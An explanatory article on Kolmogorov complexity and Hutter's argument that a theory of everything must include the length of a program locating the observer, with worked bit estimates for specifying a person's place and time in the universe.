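# The description length of an observer's location in a large universe

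## Program length as a measure of simplicity

The description length of an observer's location is the number of bits needed to specify where in a universe a particular observer is. The subject connects algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, with the part of epistemology concerned with beliefs about who and where one is. A very short program might generate an enormous universe without specifying which inhabitant's observations a scientist is trying to predict. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argued that a physical theory of everything is incomplete without a model of the observer that includes the observer's location. On this view, the length of that model counts against the theory, just as a complicated law would.

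Comparing the complexity of physical laws with that of an observer's location requires a common unit, and program length is the usual candidate. It suits physics because, as Hutter points out, a deterministic theory together with its initial conditions compactly describes a string of observations. For example, the equations of Newtonian mechanics and the planets' positions and velocities at one moment are enough to compute their positions at all later moments, so a table of those positions is unnecessary. Hutter adds that the more one can compress the data, the better one can predict what comes next.

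### Description length

One string of two million bits might be "01" repeated a million times, and another might record two million tosses of a fair coin. The coin is exactly as likely to produce the first string as the second, so their probabilities don't distinguish them, but a programmer could write a much shorter program for the first. That program can be "print 01 a million times", while the shortest one for the second is probably "print" followed by all two million bits.

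The formal definition makes this exact. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine, U, is one that can run any program written for any other. The description length of a string x, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, is

K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x,

that is, the number of bits in the shortest program p that makes U print x. The program has to produce x and nothing else. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the point with a thousand 9s in a row and a random thousand-digit number. "One thousand 9s in a row" is a complete description. "A random thousand-digit number" is just as short, but a vast number of numbers fit it, so it describes none of them.

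A sequence that looks random can have a short description. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines someone sending the first ten billion digits of π. The digits look statistically uniform, so a code based on their frequencies needs more than three bits per digit, or over thirty billion bits in all. But a one-line program can produce the same digits by summing a known series for π.

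Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Because compressible strings are rare, finding a short program for a large body of data looks like a discovery about the data.

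### The choice of machine

K(x) depends on the machine U, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. Suppose q is the shortest program for x in Python, and the reference machine runs LISP. One can write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of q. The combined program prints x, and it is longer than q by the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. The same method works in the other direction. So for any two of the standard universal machines U and V, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits, where c is a constant that depends only on the machines. Bédard notes that the constant is irrelevant for long enough strings.

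The choice of universal machine may matter a great deal for any particular string. For any string, however disordered, someone could build a universal machine with that string wired in, so that a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter treat such machines as pathological and ask that the reference machine be "natural", meaning roughly that it has a short interpreter on some agreed-upon machine. This excludes the rigged machine, because its interpreter would have to contain the wired-in string. But they concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that picking the most natural one for the purpose would be circular.

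Later writers disagree about how much the choice of universal machine matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists mostly regard the choice as insignificant, because the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a literature that finds the method highly dependent on the machine. These views seem compatible, because the theorems hold up to a constant, which can be large. The choice matters more when one turns lengths into probabilities. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, the prior probability of a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. With c = 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the factor is around 10^60. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone use one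 machine, chosen to keep the constants small. This would make results comparable, but it wouldn't show that the chosen machine is the right one.

If hypothesis A is more than 2c bits shorter than hypothesis B on one machine, it is also shorter on the other, because changing machines alters each length by at most c bits. A difference of five or ten bits between two theories therefore means little unless there is a reason to trust the machine. But a difference that grows without limit as the objects get larger will eventually exceed 2c, whatever the value of c.

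### Picking one item out of many

Suppose a program has already produced a list of N items, and each item needs its own label of the same length to identify it. There are 2^k different labels of k bits, so 2^k must be at least N. The shortest possible length is therefore log2 N bits, rounded up to a whole number. Labels for a list of eight items need 3 bits each, labels for a thousand items need 10, and labels for a million need 20. Doubling the list adds one bit to each label.

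Labels can differ in length, but if some items get shorter labels, others must get longer ones. Bédard gives the example of eight horses whose chances of winning a race are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. With labels of equal length, reporting the winner takes 3 bits. With labels of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits, it takes only 2 bits on average, though reporting a win by one of the last four takes 6. In general, the best label for an item of probability p has length log2(1/p), which equals log2 N when every item has probability 1/N.

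When labels have different lengths, a reader needs a way to tell where each one ends. Suppose the codewords for A, B, C and D are 10, 110, 1 and 0. Then 110 could mean B, C followed by A, or C, C and D. A *self-delimiting code* avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader knows as soon as a codeword is complete. This requirement limits how short the codewords can be. By Kraft's inequality, a self-delimiting code with word lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on exists if and only if the sum 2^(−l1) + 2^(−l2) + 2^(−l3) + ... is at most 1. Shorter codewords contribute larger terms to this sum. The labels in an infinite list cannot all have the same length, because infinitely many equal terms would add up to infinity.

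The Elias gamma code, named after the information theorist Peter Elias, is a simple code for positive integers with no upper limit. The codeword for a number is its binary form, preceded by one zero for each digit after the leading 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with two digits after the leading 1, so its codeword is 00101. The reader counts the zeros before the first 1 to learn how many digits follow it.

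| Number | Codewords | Bits each | Weight each | Weight of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 010, 011 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 00100 to 00111 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each row contains twice as many numbers as the one above it, and each number has a quarter of the weight, so the row total halves each time. The code covers every whole number, and the row totals 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... sum to exactly 1, so no weight is left unused.

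A number n takes 2⌊log2 n⌋ + 1 bits in this code, where the brackets denote rounding down. A million takes 39 bits, compared with 20 if the list is known beforehand to stop at a million. The additional bits encode the number's length. A more efficient encoding of the length uses fewer bits, and a refinement that Bédard describes brings a million down to 28 bits. A typical number n needs about log2 n bits, but a number with a pattern can need far fewer. For example, a tower of powers of two, 2^(2^(2^...)), may have more digits than anyone could write, but its description only needs to include the tower's height.

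### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field in the 1960s, used program lengths to assign probabilities. Imagine feeding a universal machine a stream of random bits, one coin toss each, and asking how likely its output is to begin with a given string x. A particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L). Adding these up gives the *universal prior*, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes as

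M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs supply most of the total. The set-up does not explicitly favour simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the effect by padding programs to some great length ℓ and treating all inputs of that length as equally likely. A program of length L that ignores whatever follows it is the start of 2^(ℓ−L) of those inputs, so it has a share of 2^(−L), and a program one bit longer has half that share.

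Solomonoff's original sum did not converge. Bédard shows why with a program that prints x and ignores the rest of its input. If every continuation counts as a separate program, there are 2^n continuations of n bits, each with a relative weight of 2^(−n), so every value of n adds the same amount and the total is infinite. Requiring the programs to be self-delimiting fixes this, because by Kraft's inequality their weights then sum to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities.

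Self-delimiting programs can also be joined without separators. A 300-bit program followed by a 40-bit program has 340 bits, and the combined program's weight is the product of the two weights, so adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Similarly, K of a pair equals, up to a constant, K of one member plus the length of the shortest program that produces the other from the first one's shortest program.

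*Solomonoff induction* uses M for prediction. It starts with all programs, weighted by length, and discards those whose output disagrees with the data as they arrive. The probability of each possible next bit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting it. The probability that b comes next after x is therefore M(xb)/M(x). Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs survive, a 10-bit program that would print a 1 next and a 12-bit program that would print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio four to one, so the probability of a 1 is 80 per cent. If a 0 appears, the shorter program is discarded. With a realistic set of programs, a long unbroken run of 1s drives the probability of another 1 towards certainty. A program that merely contains the past data word for word also survives, but it is about as long as the data, so it has hardly any weight unless the data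 have no pattern.

The method is attractive because it rules out no computable process in advance, and if some computable process generates the data, its total error stays below a finite bound however long the run. But the chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) holds that any prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so in this sense there is no universal prior. This is hard to deny, since we are free to choose the machine that defines the prior.

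Nobody can compute the prior exactly, even in principle. For K, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute K(x) for any x. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order, find the first whose description length exceeds a billion bits, and print it. The larger program contains the K-calculator, the number one billion (59 bits in the Elias gamma code) and a few instructions. If its total length is less than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program so short can print. If the calculator is too long for that, replacing a billion with a large enough number restores the contradiction, because a large number n takes far fewer than n bits to write down.

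M(x) and K(x) can be approximated. Running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far gives a total that rises towards M(x), though there is no general way to tell how close it is. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and a shorter program may exist. Estimates of how many bits it takes to specify a law of physics or a position are mostly upper limits of this sort. Counting arguments like the one behind log2 N give lower limits for typical members of a collection, but a particular member may have a shorter description.

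### Observers and centered worlds

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things might be, and a *centered world* is a possible world with a marked person, place and time. Two people in the same universe share a possible world but have different centered worlds, like two copies of a city map with the "you are here" dot in different places.

An *observer-moment* is a brief segment of one observer's experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves its duration open in *Observation Selection Theory* because any fine enough division into equal segments gives the same answers. In his example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. At every moment, he should assign probability 2/3 to being in the first room.

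Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a *reference class*, the actual observers you count yourself among. People disagree about which observers belong in the class, and the answer can change the probabilities.

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom rejects, is that your existence is evidence for worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain.

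If two observers are created when a fair coin lands heads and one when it lands tails, and everyone wakes in the dark, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 and SIA gives it 2/3. Within a single world, both rules assign equal probability to each observer who might be you, whereas UDASSA weights each observer-moment by the universal prior.

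## A description of the universe plus a description of the observer

In everyday science, nobody mentions which part of the universe an observer is looking at, because this is easy to specify. Hutter's argument begins with an artificial universe in which specifying it is as hard as specifying the physics.

### The All-a-Carte universe

Hutter's "All-a-Carte" universe is the sequence of bits formed by writing the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joining them end to end. It begins 110111001011101111000 and never stops. A program for it only has to count and print, so it is a few lines long, yet its output contains every finite string of bits. A string that starts with 1 is itself a number on the list, and a string that starts with 0 appears inside the number formed by putting a 1 in front of it.

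Suppose that our universe has a finite history, which could be stored in a data file u, like a high-resolution three-dimensional film running from the big bang to the end. Since u is a finite string of bits, the All-a-Carte universe contains it. The counting program is therefore a perfect theory of everything, in the sense that its output includes a complete and correct record of our past and future. An endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly contain u as well, and Hutter thinks the binary digits of √2 probably do too.

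Suppose an observer has recorded a thousand bits and wants to predict the next one. Her record occurs infinitely many times in the string. But every pattern of n bits has the same long-run frequency, 2^(−n), so her record followed by a 0 is as common as her record followed by a 1. The theory therefore assigns even odds to the next bit and to every bit after that, whatever she has seen so far.

An observer who knew her location could predict what she would see. In Hutter's miniature example, someone who knew that she was at the centre of the universe 001011011 could predict that she would see 0010 to her left and 1011 to her right. But specifying a location in the All-a-Carte universe takes many bits. If we read u as a binary number, it is the u-th number on the list, so its index is u itself. Counting bits from the start of the string doesn't shorten the description. The numbers with n digits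 begin after (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 bits, so writing down the position of one of them takes roughly n + log2 n bits. For a file of a million bits, that is about twenty bits more than the file itself.

A shorter locator is possible only if u itself has a short description. For instance, the locator might contain the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, compute u from them, and search the string for it. But such a locator already contains a conventional theory of physics, so the counting program adds nothing. Hutter ranks the All-a-Carte theory as the longest of those he considers because he assumes that its locator has to write u out in full. Even with the shortest possible locator, the theory would be about as long as ordinary physics.

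### How observers lost their place

Hutter presents the All-a-Carte universe as the end of a progression that began with sensible steps. Each step enlarges the world and lengthens the description needed to locate the observer in it.

| Model | What it offers | What the observer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric (a young child's) | A world centred on the observer, at (0,0,0) | Nothing |
| Geocentric | One world shared by everybody, with good predictions of planetary motion for its time | Which person |
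| Heliocentric | A much simpler account of the planets and, after Kepler, a more accurate one | Which planet, and a conversion to Earth-centred coordinates |
| Modern cosmology | A history of billions of galaxies | Which galaxy and which star |
| Multiverse with varying properties | A reason why a universe like ours exists | Which universe |
| All computable universes | Every universe that a program can generate | The program for ours |
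| All-a-Carte | Every finite string | The whole history, or a program that computes it |

The move to a Sun-centred system shows the trade-off. Copernicus's model didn't predict the sky any better than Ptolemy's at first, but it had far fewer parameters to fit by experiment. However, it left unexplained why people live on this planet and not another. The trade-off was worthwhile, as was the later move to a universe of billions of galaxies. Hutter estimates that little more than a hundred bits would pick out one living person in the visible universe, which is a tiny addition to the description compared with the improvement in prediction.

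Multiverse theories can make the description of the observer much longer by moving information into it from the laws of physics. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that every black hole produces a new universe, whose properties may differ from those of its parent. This would explain why a universe with our properties exists, but it doesn't predict the properties that physicists will measure here. To predict those, one has to specify which universe is ours. String theory has a similar problem. It has essentially no free parameters, whereas the standard model of particle physics has about twenty, but string theorists still have to specify how the extra dimensions of space are curled up. Hutter reckons that this takes about as much description as the standard model with gravity added.

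A single universe can cause the same problem if it is large enough, and Hutter sees no sharp distinction between a universe and a multiverse. Two cosmology papers reached a similar conclusion without using program lengths. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) considers a universe so big that all the data we possess probably recur somewhere else. A theory T of its dynamics and quantum state gives *third-person* probabilities, which are probabilities for what the universe contains. It can't give *first-person* probabilities for what we will observe next, because it contains no information about which copy is us. *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) therefore adds a probability distribution ξ over the copies, named after photocopying, and tests the pair (T, ξ) against observations. This has the same structure as Hutter's proposal, except that Hutter also penalizes the observer's part according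 to its length, whereas a physicist posits ξ and checks the pair against the data.

### World program and locator

Hutter's *complete theory of everything* combines a theory of the universe with a description of the observer. It has up to five ingredients: the initial conditions, the rule by which the universe evolves, the observer's location, any random noise, and the observer's powers of perception. In the first version of his selection rule, Hutter leaves out noise and perception and prefers the theory with the smallest total description length for the initial conditions, evolution rule and location.

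The formal version treats an observer as something like a video camera that films part of the world and stores the result as a growing string of bits. This lets Hutter avoid questions about how a theory refers to unobservable things such as electrons. Nobody observes an electron directly, but a camera can film the dial of the instrument that detects it. A complete theory then consists of two programs for the universal machine U:

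U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

The world program q prints the universe u, coded as a string. The locator s has access to u and prints the observations o. It specifies where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register. Suppose the observer has recorded t bits so far. A pair (q, s) is acceptable if the first t bits of its output match the record exactly, and Hutter's rule is:

among the acceptable pairs, choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

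To make a forecast, one runs the chosen pair past bit t. Without some such preference for shortness, matching past data couldn't select a theory, because for every theory there is another that agrees with it until tomorrow and then differs. The rule ranks this rival lower because it usually needs extra instructions to specify the date and the change.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, takes the memory capacity of a human brain to be at least in the petabyte range, or around 10^16 bits. The shortest description of a human-like brain state assembled at random would be about that long. The brain state of a person who really lived has a far shorter description, consisting of a short program that generates the history of the universe from its laws and another that extracts the person from that history. Leuenberger assumes that physics is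 deterministic. If it isn't, the description also has to include the chance events that shaped the person.

Hutter applies the rule to the old dispute between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy, taking as data all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric world program, q_G, describes the observed motions more or less directly, so its locator s_G is simple. The heliocentric program q_H is shorter, but its locator s_H has to convert the motions into what people see from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would win if and only if

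Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G).

If, say, the heliocentric laws were 500 bits shorter and the conversion took 200 bits, the heliocentric theory would win by 300.

Neither model was perfect, so Hutter adds a table b that lists the bits a theory gets wrong or leaves out, and compares Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). The geocentric model needs a longer table because it is less accurate, and Hutter considers this decisive. The table also makes it possible to compare theories that cover only part of experience. A theory of the planets makes no predictions about the positions of cars, but if its rivals don't either, the missing bits add the same amount to every total and don't affect the comparison.

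### Theories that involve chance

Physicists generally take quantum events to be random, so their theories give probabilities for observations instead of a single string. Let Q(u) be the probability of universe u according to the theory, and S(o|u) the probability that the observer records o if the universe is u. The probability of the data is then

P(o) = the sum of S(o|u) × Q(u) over all universes u.

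As with the horse race, the best label for an outcome of probability p has log2(1/p) bits. The full description of the data therefore has length

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(o)|,

where the first two terms are the lengths of programs that compute the probabilities. The third term measures how much the theory leaves to chance. It is zero for a deterministic theory that fits the data, and it grows by one bit every time the theory gives even odds on something and the observer records the result.

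Hutter's example, with one misprinted digit corrected, is the string 1100100100001111110110101010, which is the first 28 digits of π in binary. The hypothesis that it came from 28 tosses of a fair coin has a very short program but a third term of 28 bits, whereas the π hypothesis needs a longer program and reduces the third term to zero. If the π program is 100 bits longer than the coin program, the coin hypothesis gives the shorter total for this string, and the π hypothesis does once the string has more than 100 digits.

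The third term also prevents a theorist from saving bits by choosing the observer's location at random. Suppose a universe contains N observers and only one of them has the data o. The locator could give that observer's number on a list, which takes about log2 N bits. Or it could be a very short program that picks one of the N at random. S(o|u) is then 1/N, so |log2 P(o)| goes up by log2 N, and the total is about the same as with the list.

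Measured constants, such as the mass of a particle, also add modestly to the description length. With n observations, a well-behaved theory needs each constant to an accuracy of about 1/√n, which takes around ½ log2 n bits. For a million observations, that is about ten bits per constant, plus an overhead that depends on the theory.

### Ensembles that are simpler than their members

A description of a whole collection can be much shorter than a description of one thing in it. "All strings of a million bits" is a short phrase, while a typical string of a million bits takes about a million bits to describe. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, Tegmark (1996) used this fact to argue that the universe is far simpler than it looks.

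Tegmark's argument depends on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in a separate branch of a single wavefunction. He imagines a physicist called Angélica who prepares n silver atoms in the same state and measures a property of each that may turn out "up" or "down". Afterwards the wavefunction contains 2^n versions of Angélica, each with a different list of n results. A program for the entire wavefunction needs only the simple initial state and the equation that governs its evolution, so the experiment adds no information. But describing one Angélica's results usually takes n bits.

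Tegmark extends this to the whole sky. He suggests that the early universe was in a simple, highly symmetrical state that, by the uncertainty principle, included tiny differences in density in superposition. Gravity amplified these differences, so the wavefunction now includes branches in which the Earth formed here and others in which it formed a metre further north. Observers constantly interact with their surroundings, which prevents them from perceiving more than one branch. Each observer therefore sees a complicated arrangement of stars, although the whole wavefunction still has its original symmetry and short description.

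As Tegmark acknowledges, the argument fails if measurements select one outcome, since every measurement of this kind then adds a bit to the description of the world. Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that the branches must also stay completely isolated from one another. His more basic objection is that physics is only concerned with the information observers can perceive, which remains as large as ever. He compares the simple wavefunction to Borges's Library of Babel, where a one-line rule covers all the books but an individual book still has a long description. Hutter's sum includes both quantities. If all the outcomes occur, Angélica's locator needs n bits to specify her branch. If only one occurs, her list has probability 2^(−n), so the chance term is n bits. Her results add n bits in either case, so this way of counting gives no reason to prefer one interpretation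 to the other.

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who generates every universe that a program can generate, by running all possible programs on one machine. The machine divides its time among the programs, a technique called *dovetailing*, because if it ran them one after another, the first program that never stopped would block the rest. It gives every second step to the first program, every second one of the remaining steps to the second program, and so on, so that each program eventually reaches every stage of its computation. The instructions for this are very short, whereas most individual universes have no description much shorter than their own histories. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes less information than computing just one.

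This is true of a typical universe, but Schmidhuber thinks that ours is highly regular. If a short program generates our universe, computing everything else as well shortens the description very little. It shortens it a lot only if our history contains a lot of genuine randomness, which a program for our universe alone would have to list. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber predicted that apparently random events such as radioactive decay follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program produces. He had no evidence for such a pattern, and suggested that nobody had looked for one systematically.

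### Why running every program explains nothing by itself

The program that runs all programs is extremely short and, if our universe is computable, its output is certain to include us. But an observer who wants to predict anything has to find our universe in the output first. Hutter pictures that output as a table with one row for each program. The machine prints the table as a single string by going back and forth along the diagonals. The locator has to specify a row, and the only general way to do so is to give the program that generates it. If the program for our physics has 5,000 bits, it takes about 5,000 bits to specify our universe's row.

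Formally, let q* be the program that runs everything, and let (q, s) be any complete theory. One can build a new locator s* by joining three parts: a fixed program that looks up a row and applies a locator to it, then q, then s. The pair (q*, s*) yields exactly the same observations as (q, s), and

Length(q*) + Length(s*) = Length(q) + Length(s) + a constant,

where the constant covers the program that runs everything and the look-up instructions. So whatever theory physicists eventually arrive at, the all-programs multiverse combined with that theory is almost as good, and without it the multiverse predicts nothing.

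Hutter's rule favors the theory of a single universe, but only by this constant. That is weak evidence against the other universes, since changing the reference machine can also shift description lengths by a constant. The rule shows that a multiverse can't replace physics, but it leaves open whether a multiverse exists.

Schmidhuber's work already contained part of the solution. In his 1997 paper, he applied the universal prior to entire histories of the universe and concluded that we should expect ours to remain regular. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adds that the probability that you are in universe x, given that you exist, is proportional to the prior probability P(x), provided that x contains you. It also points out that infinitely many universes cannot all have the same positive probability, a weighting Tegmark had suggested for his own, later multiverse of mathematical structures.

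But this formula requires only that you are somewhere in x, and doesn't account for how hard you are to find there. The combined output of all programs, treated as one more universe, contains you and has a very short program, so the formula gives it a high probability even though it is useless for prediction. Hutter notes that Schmidhuber discussed observers, but informally. Hutter made the observer a separate program and counted its length as well.

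### The assumptions behind the method

Hutter (2018), in *Introduction to Algorithmic Information Theory and Tutorial*, claims that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to tell a theory of everything from a "theory of nothing". The All-a-Carte universe provides a good argument that it is necessary. Whether it is sufficient depends on five assumptions that Hutter lists: an observer's experience is a single string of bits that grows with time; an objective world exists independently of any observer; a program can compute that world; the observer is a computable process within it; and the programs for the world and the observer are random choices.

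Leuenberger objects to Hutter's suggestion that the string of bits could be the signals in a person's sensory nerves. Damage to the visual cortex changes a person's experience even though the signals from her eyes stay the same. He therefore takes the data to be a sequence of states of the whole brain. This change seems reasonable and keeps the two-part structure, but the locator now also has to compute the brain states, because a record of particles doesn't list them.

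The assumption of a computable world is more contentious. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so no program could reproduce our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such truths limit what we can know about the universe, not what the universe can compute. The first paper's conclusion would follow only if some physical process had to solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve to get from one state to the next, and there is no evidence of any such process. The reply seems right, because a computer can run a program step by step even if nobody can prove whether it will ever stop. But it rebuts only one argument against a computable universe, and is not evidence that ours is computable.

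The exact position of a particle in continuous space would take infinitely many digits to write. To handle this, Hutter lists all the points of space and time whose coordinates are fractions, and writes a 1 for each point that a particle occupies and a 0 for each empty one. If particles have some size, this infinite string describes a continuous universe exactly. It is a further assumption that a finite program can print the string. Tegmark's later paper, *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), requires the relations that define the universe to be computable in a finite number of steps, but does not require a program to compute how the universe develops over time. Hutter needs a program with an output, because the locator has to read that output.

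Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, does without an objective world. He starts from the state of an observer, meaning all the information in the observer's memory and current observations, represented as a finite string of bits. His single postulate is that a form of the universal prior determines the chances of the observer's next state, so a state is more likely the more it can be compressed given the present one. He proves that, in the long run, it will appear to such an observer as if there were an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Because this approach has no world program, it needs no separate bits to specify the observer's place in its output. Hutter tentatively suggests that if the best pair turns out to have a substantial world program, this might be evidence for an objective reality. That argument needs a clear division between what q and s compute, which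 is open to question because a locator can do some of the world program's computation.

The last assumption is the reason to prefer short descriptions. Hutter supposes that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some great length. By the padding argument of the previous section, the shortest program that fits the data then gets a far larger share of the probability than any other single program. But this derivation covers only observers who see their entire universe and so need no locator. The same counting works for a world program joined to a locator, provided that random bits choose the locator too. Observers whose locations have shorter descriptions are then more probable. Someone could reject the assumption that random bits choose the locator and accept the rest of Hutter's framework, for example by choosing the universe with random bits and then giving all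 the observers in it equal chances, as SSA does for the members of a reference class.

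## The number of bits a location takes

Hutter estimates that locating one living person takes little more than a hundred bits. His locator uses the output of the world program to sort all the stars that have ever existed by the date they formed, then gives the Sun's position in the list. He assumes about 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each. Stars last around five billion years on average and the universe is 14 billion years old, so he multiplies the number of stars by three to include those that have burned out. Identifying one star among 3 × 10^22 takes log2(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111.

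Errors in the astronomical estimates hardly affect this total. Without the factor of three, the Sun's index would be less than two bits shorter, and with a hundred times as many stars it would be seven bits longer. Hutter's list of 7 billion contains only the people alive at one time, so strictly speaking the locator also needs a date. A list of everybody who has ever lived would avoid this, but it has roughly 100 billion entries, so an index into it takes 37 bits instead of 33.

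Specifying an observer-moment requires a time as well as a person. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds, so choosing one takes about 31 bits, which brings Hutter's total to 142 bits.

These figures cover only the index numbers. The locator also needs programs to identify a star, a planet and a person in the output of the world program, which might be only a list of particle positions. Coordinates avoid the need for most of these programs, but the numbers are longer.

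### Coordinates

A one-line rule generates the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* points out that describing a small piece from deep inside the picture requires both the rule and the piece's exact location. Each time we double the magnification, we have to specify which quarter of the current view to keep, which takes two bits. In three-dimensional space we have to choose one of eight parts, which takes three bits, and halving an interval of time takes one.

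The edge of the observable universe is now about 46.5 billion light years away, or 4.4 × 10^26 metres. (The distance exceeds 14 billion light years because space has been expanding while the light travelled.) The working for an address to the nearest metre and second is:

volume = (4/3)π × (4.4 × 10^26)^3 = 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, which takes 268 bits

time since the big bang = 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, which takes 59 bits

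The total is 327 bits. Hutter mentions only briefly that coordinates would take more bits than an index, but still very few.

A much finer grid would use the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, and the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. Physicists get these units by combining the constants of gravity, quantum mechanics and relativity, and many suspect that no smaller length or time has physical meaning. Going from a metre to a Planck length takes almost 116 halvings in each of the three dimensions, which adds 347 bits. Going from a second to a Planck time adds another 144. An address at this resolution therefore takes about 820 bits.

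A locator wouldn't need all 820 bits even if the world program used a grid of Planck-sized cells. It could give the leading digits of each coordinate and fill in the rest with zeros, since the chosen cubic metre contains the person's brain wherever exactly the cube's corner lies. Encoding the number of zeros takes fewer than thirty bits in the Elias gamma code.

Motion is harder to handle. The Solar System moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the radiation left over from the big bang, so a person passes through a fixed cubic metre in a few millionths of a second. To extract a second of experience, the locator has to follow the person. It could include a velocity, which takes about 62 bits for speeds up to 1,000 kilometres per second, specified to the nearest metre per second. For an observer like Hutter's video camera, the locator also has to give the direction the camera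 points and how far it is tilted, which takes about 24 bits to the nearest degree.

Following a proposal by Wei Dai, Hal Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, multiplies the weight of a universe by the fraction of its resources that goes into a particular observer-moment. If "resources" means space and time, a 1.4-litre brain occupies about 2^(−336) of the observable universe's history during one second, so multiplying by this fraction has the same effect as adding 336 bits to the description. The coordinates of a brain-sized cell take the same number of bits, because if a universe divides into N equal cells, each one is 1/N of it.

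### Searching by description

A locator can also describe its target, list everything that matches the description, and pick one item by its index in the list. If the description takes D bits and N things match it, the total is D + log2 N bits. A more specific description reduces the total only if it shortens the index by more than it lengthens the description.

*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, mentions an estimate that 10^44 creatures have lived on Earth. An index into a list of all of them takes 147 bits, compared with 37 for a list of humans. Telling the locator to search only for humans therefore shortens the description if the extra instructions take fewer than 110 bits, which is less than fourteen characters of ordinary text. The instructions can use any property that the observer has and nearly all other creatures lack, so they don't have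 to define humanity properly. But it is hard to think of such a property that a program could test in so few bits, starting from particles.

Hutter's index takes 185 fewer bits than coordinates to the nearest metre and second, so a locator that uses the index is shorter overall only if the programs that recognise stars, planets and people fit into 185 bits. This seems very unlikely. A locator that uses coordinates is therefore probably a shorter program, even though Hutter is right that the coordinates themselves are longer numbers. The exception is a locator that already needs a definition of a person to read off what the person observes. It can reuse that definition to make the list, which adds almost no bits.

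Various mixtures are possible:

| Address | Bits for place | Bits for time | Total | What the locator has to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, planet and person by number | 111 | 31 | 142 | Stars, planets and people |
| Star and planet by number, then a square metre of the surface | 127 | 59 | 186 | Stars and planets |
| Galaxy by number, then coordinates measured from its centre | 242 | 59 | 301 | Galaxies and their centres |
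| Coordinates in the observable universe | 268 | 59 | 327 | Nothing |

Replacing the index of people with a position on the Earth's surface takes 44 more bits, but the locator no longer needs a definition of a person, which seems likely to take more than that. Using the centre of the Milky Way as a landmark saves only 26 bits over plain coordinates, and a program that recognises the centres of galaxies is probably longer than 26 bits. The saving is small because the length of an address depends on the logarithm of distance, so a landmark ten times closer to the observer shortens the address by only ten bits.

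A unique landmark can save far more bits, because it doesn't need an index number. If the heaviest object of some easily described kind were within a kilometre of an observer, her position relative to it would take only 32 bits. We don't know of any such object near any of us.

### Overheads and extra volume

These totals are correct only if the machine already has the number of digits to read. Otherwise, the numbers need a self-delimiting code. With the refined code that encodes a million in 28 bits, the Sun's index takes up to 87 bits, the Earth's takes 4 and the person's takes up to 43. This raises Hutter's total from 111 bits to 134.

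A locator has access to the whole universe, so it can avoid most of the overhead of marking where an index ends. It can count the stars, calculate that an index to them needs 75 bits, and read exactly 75. The instructions for doing this also take some bits, but not many. This method fails if there are infinitely many stars, in which case each index must encode where it ends.

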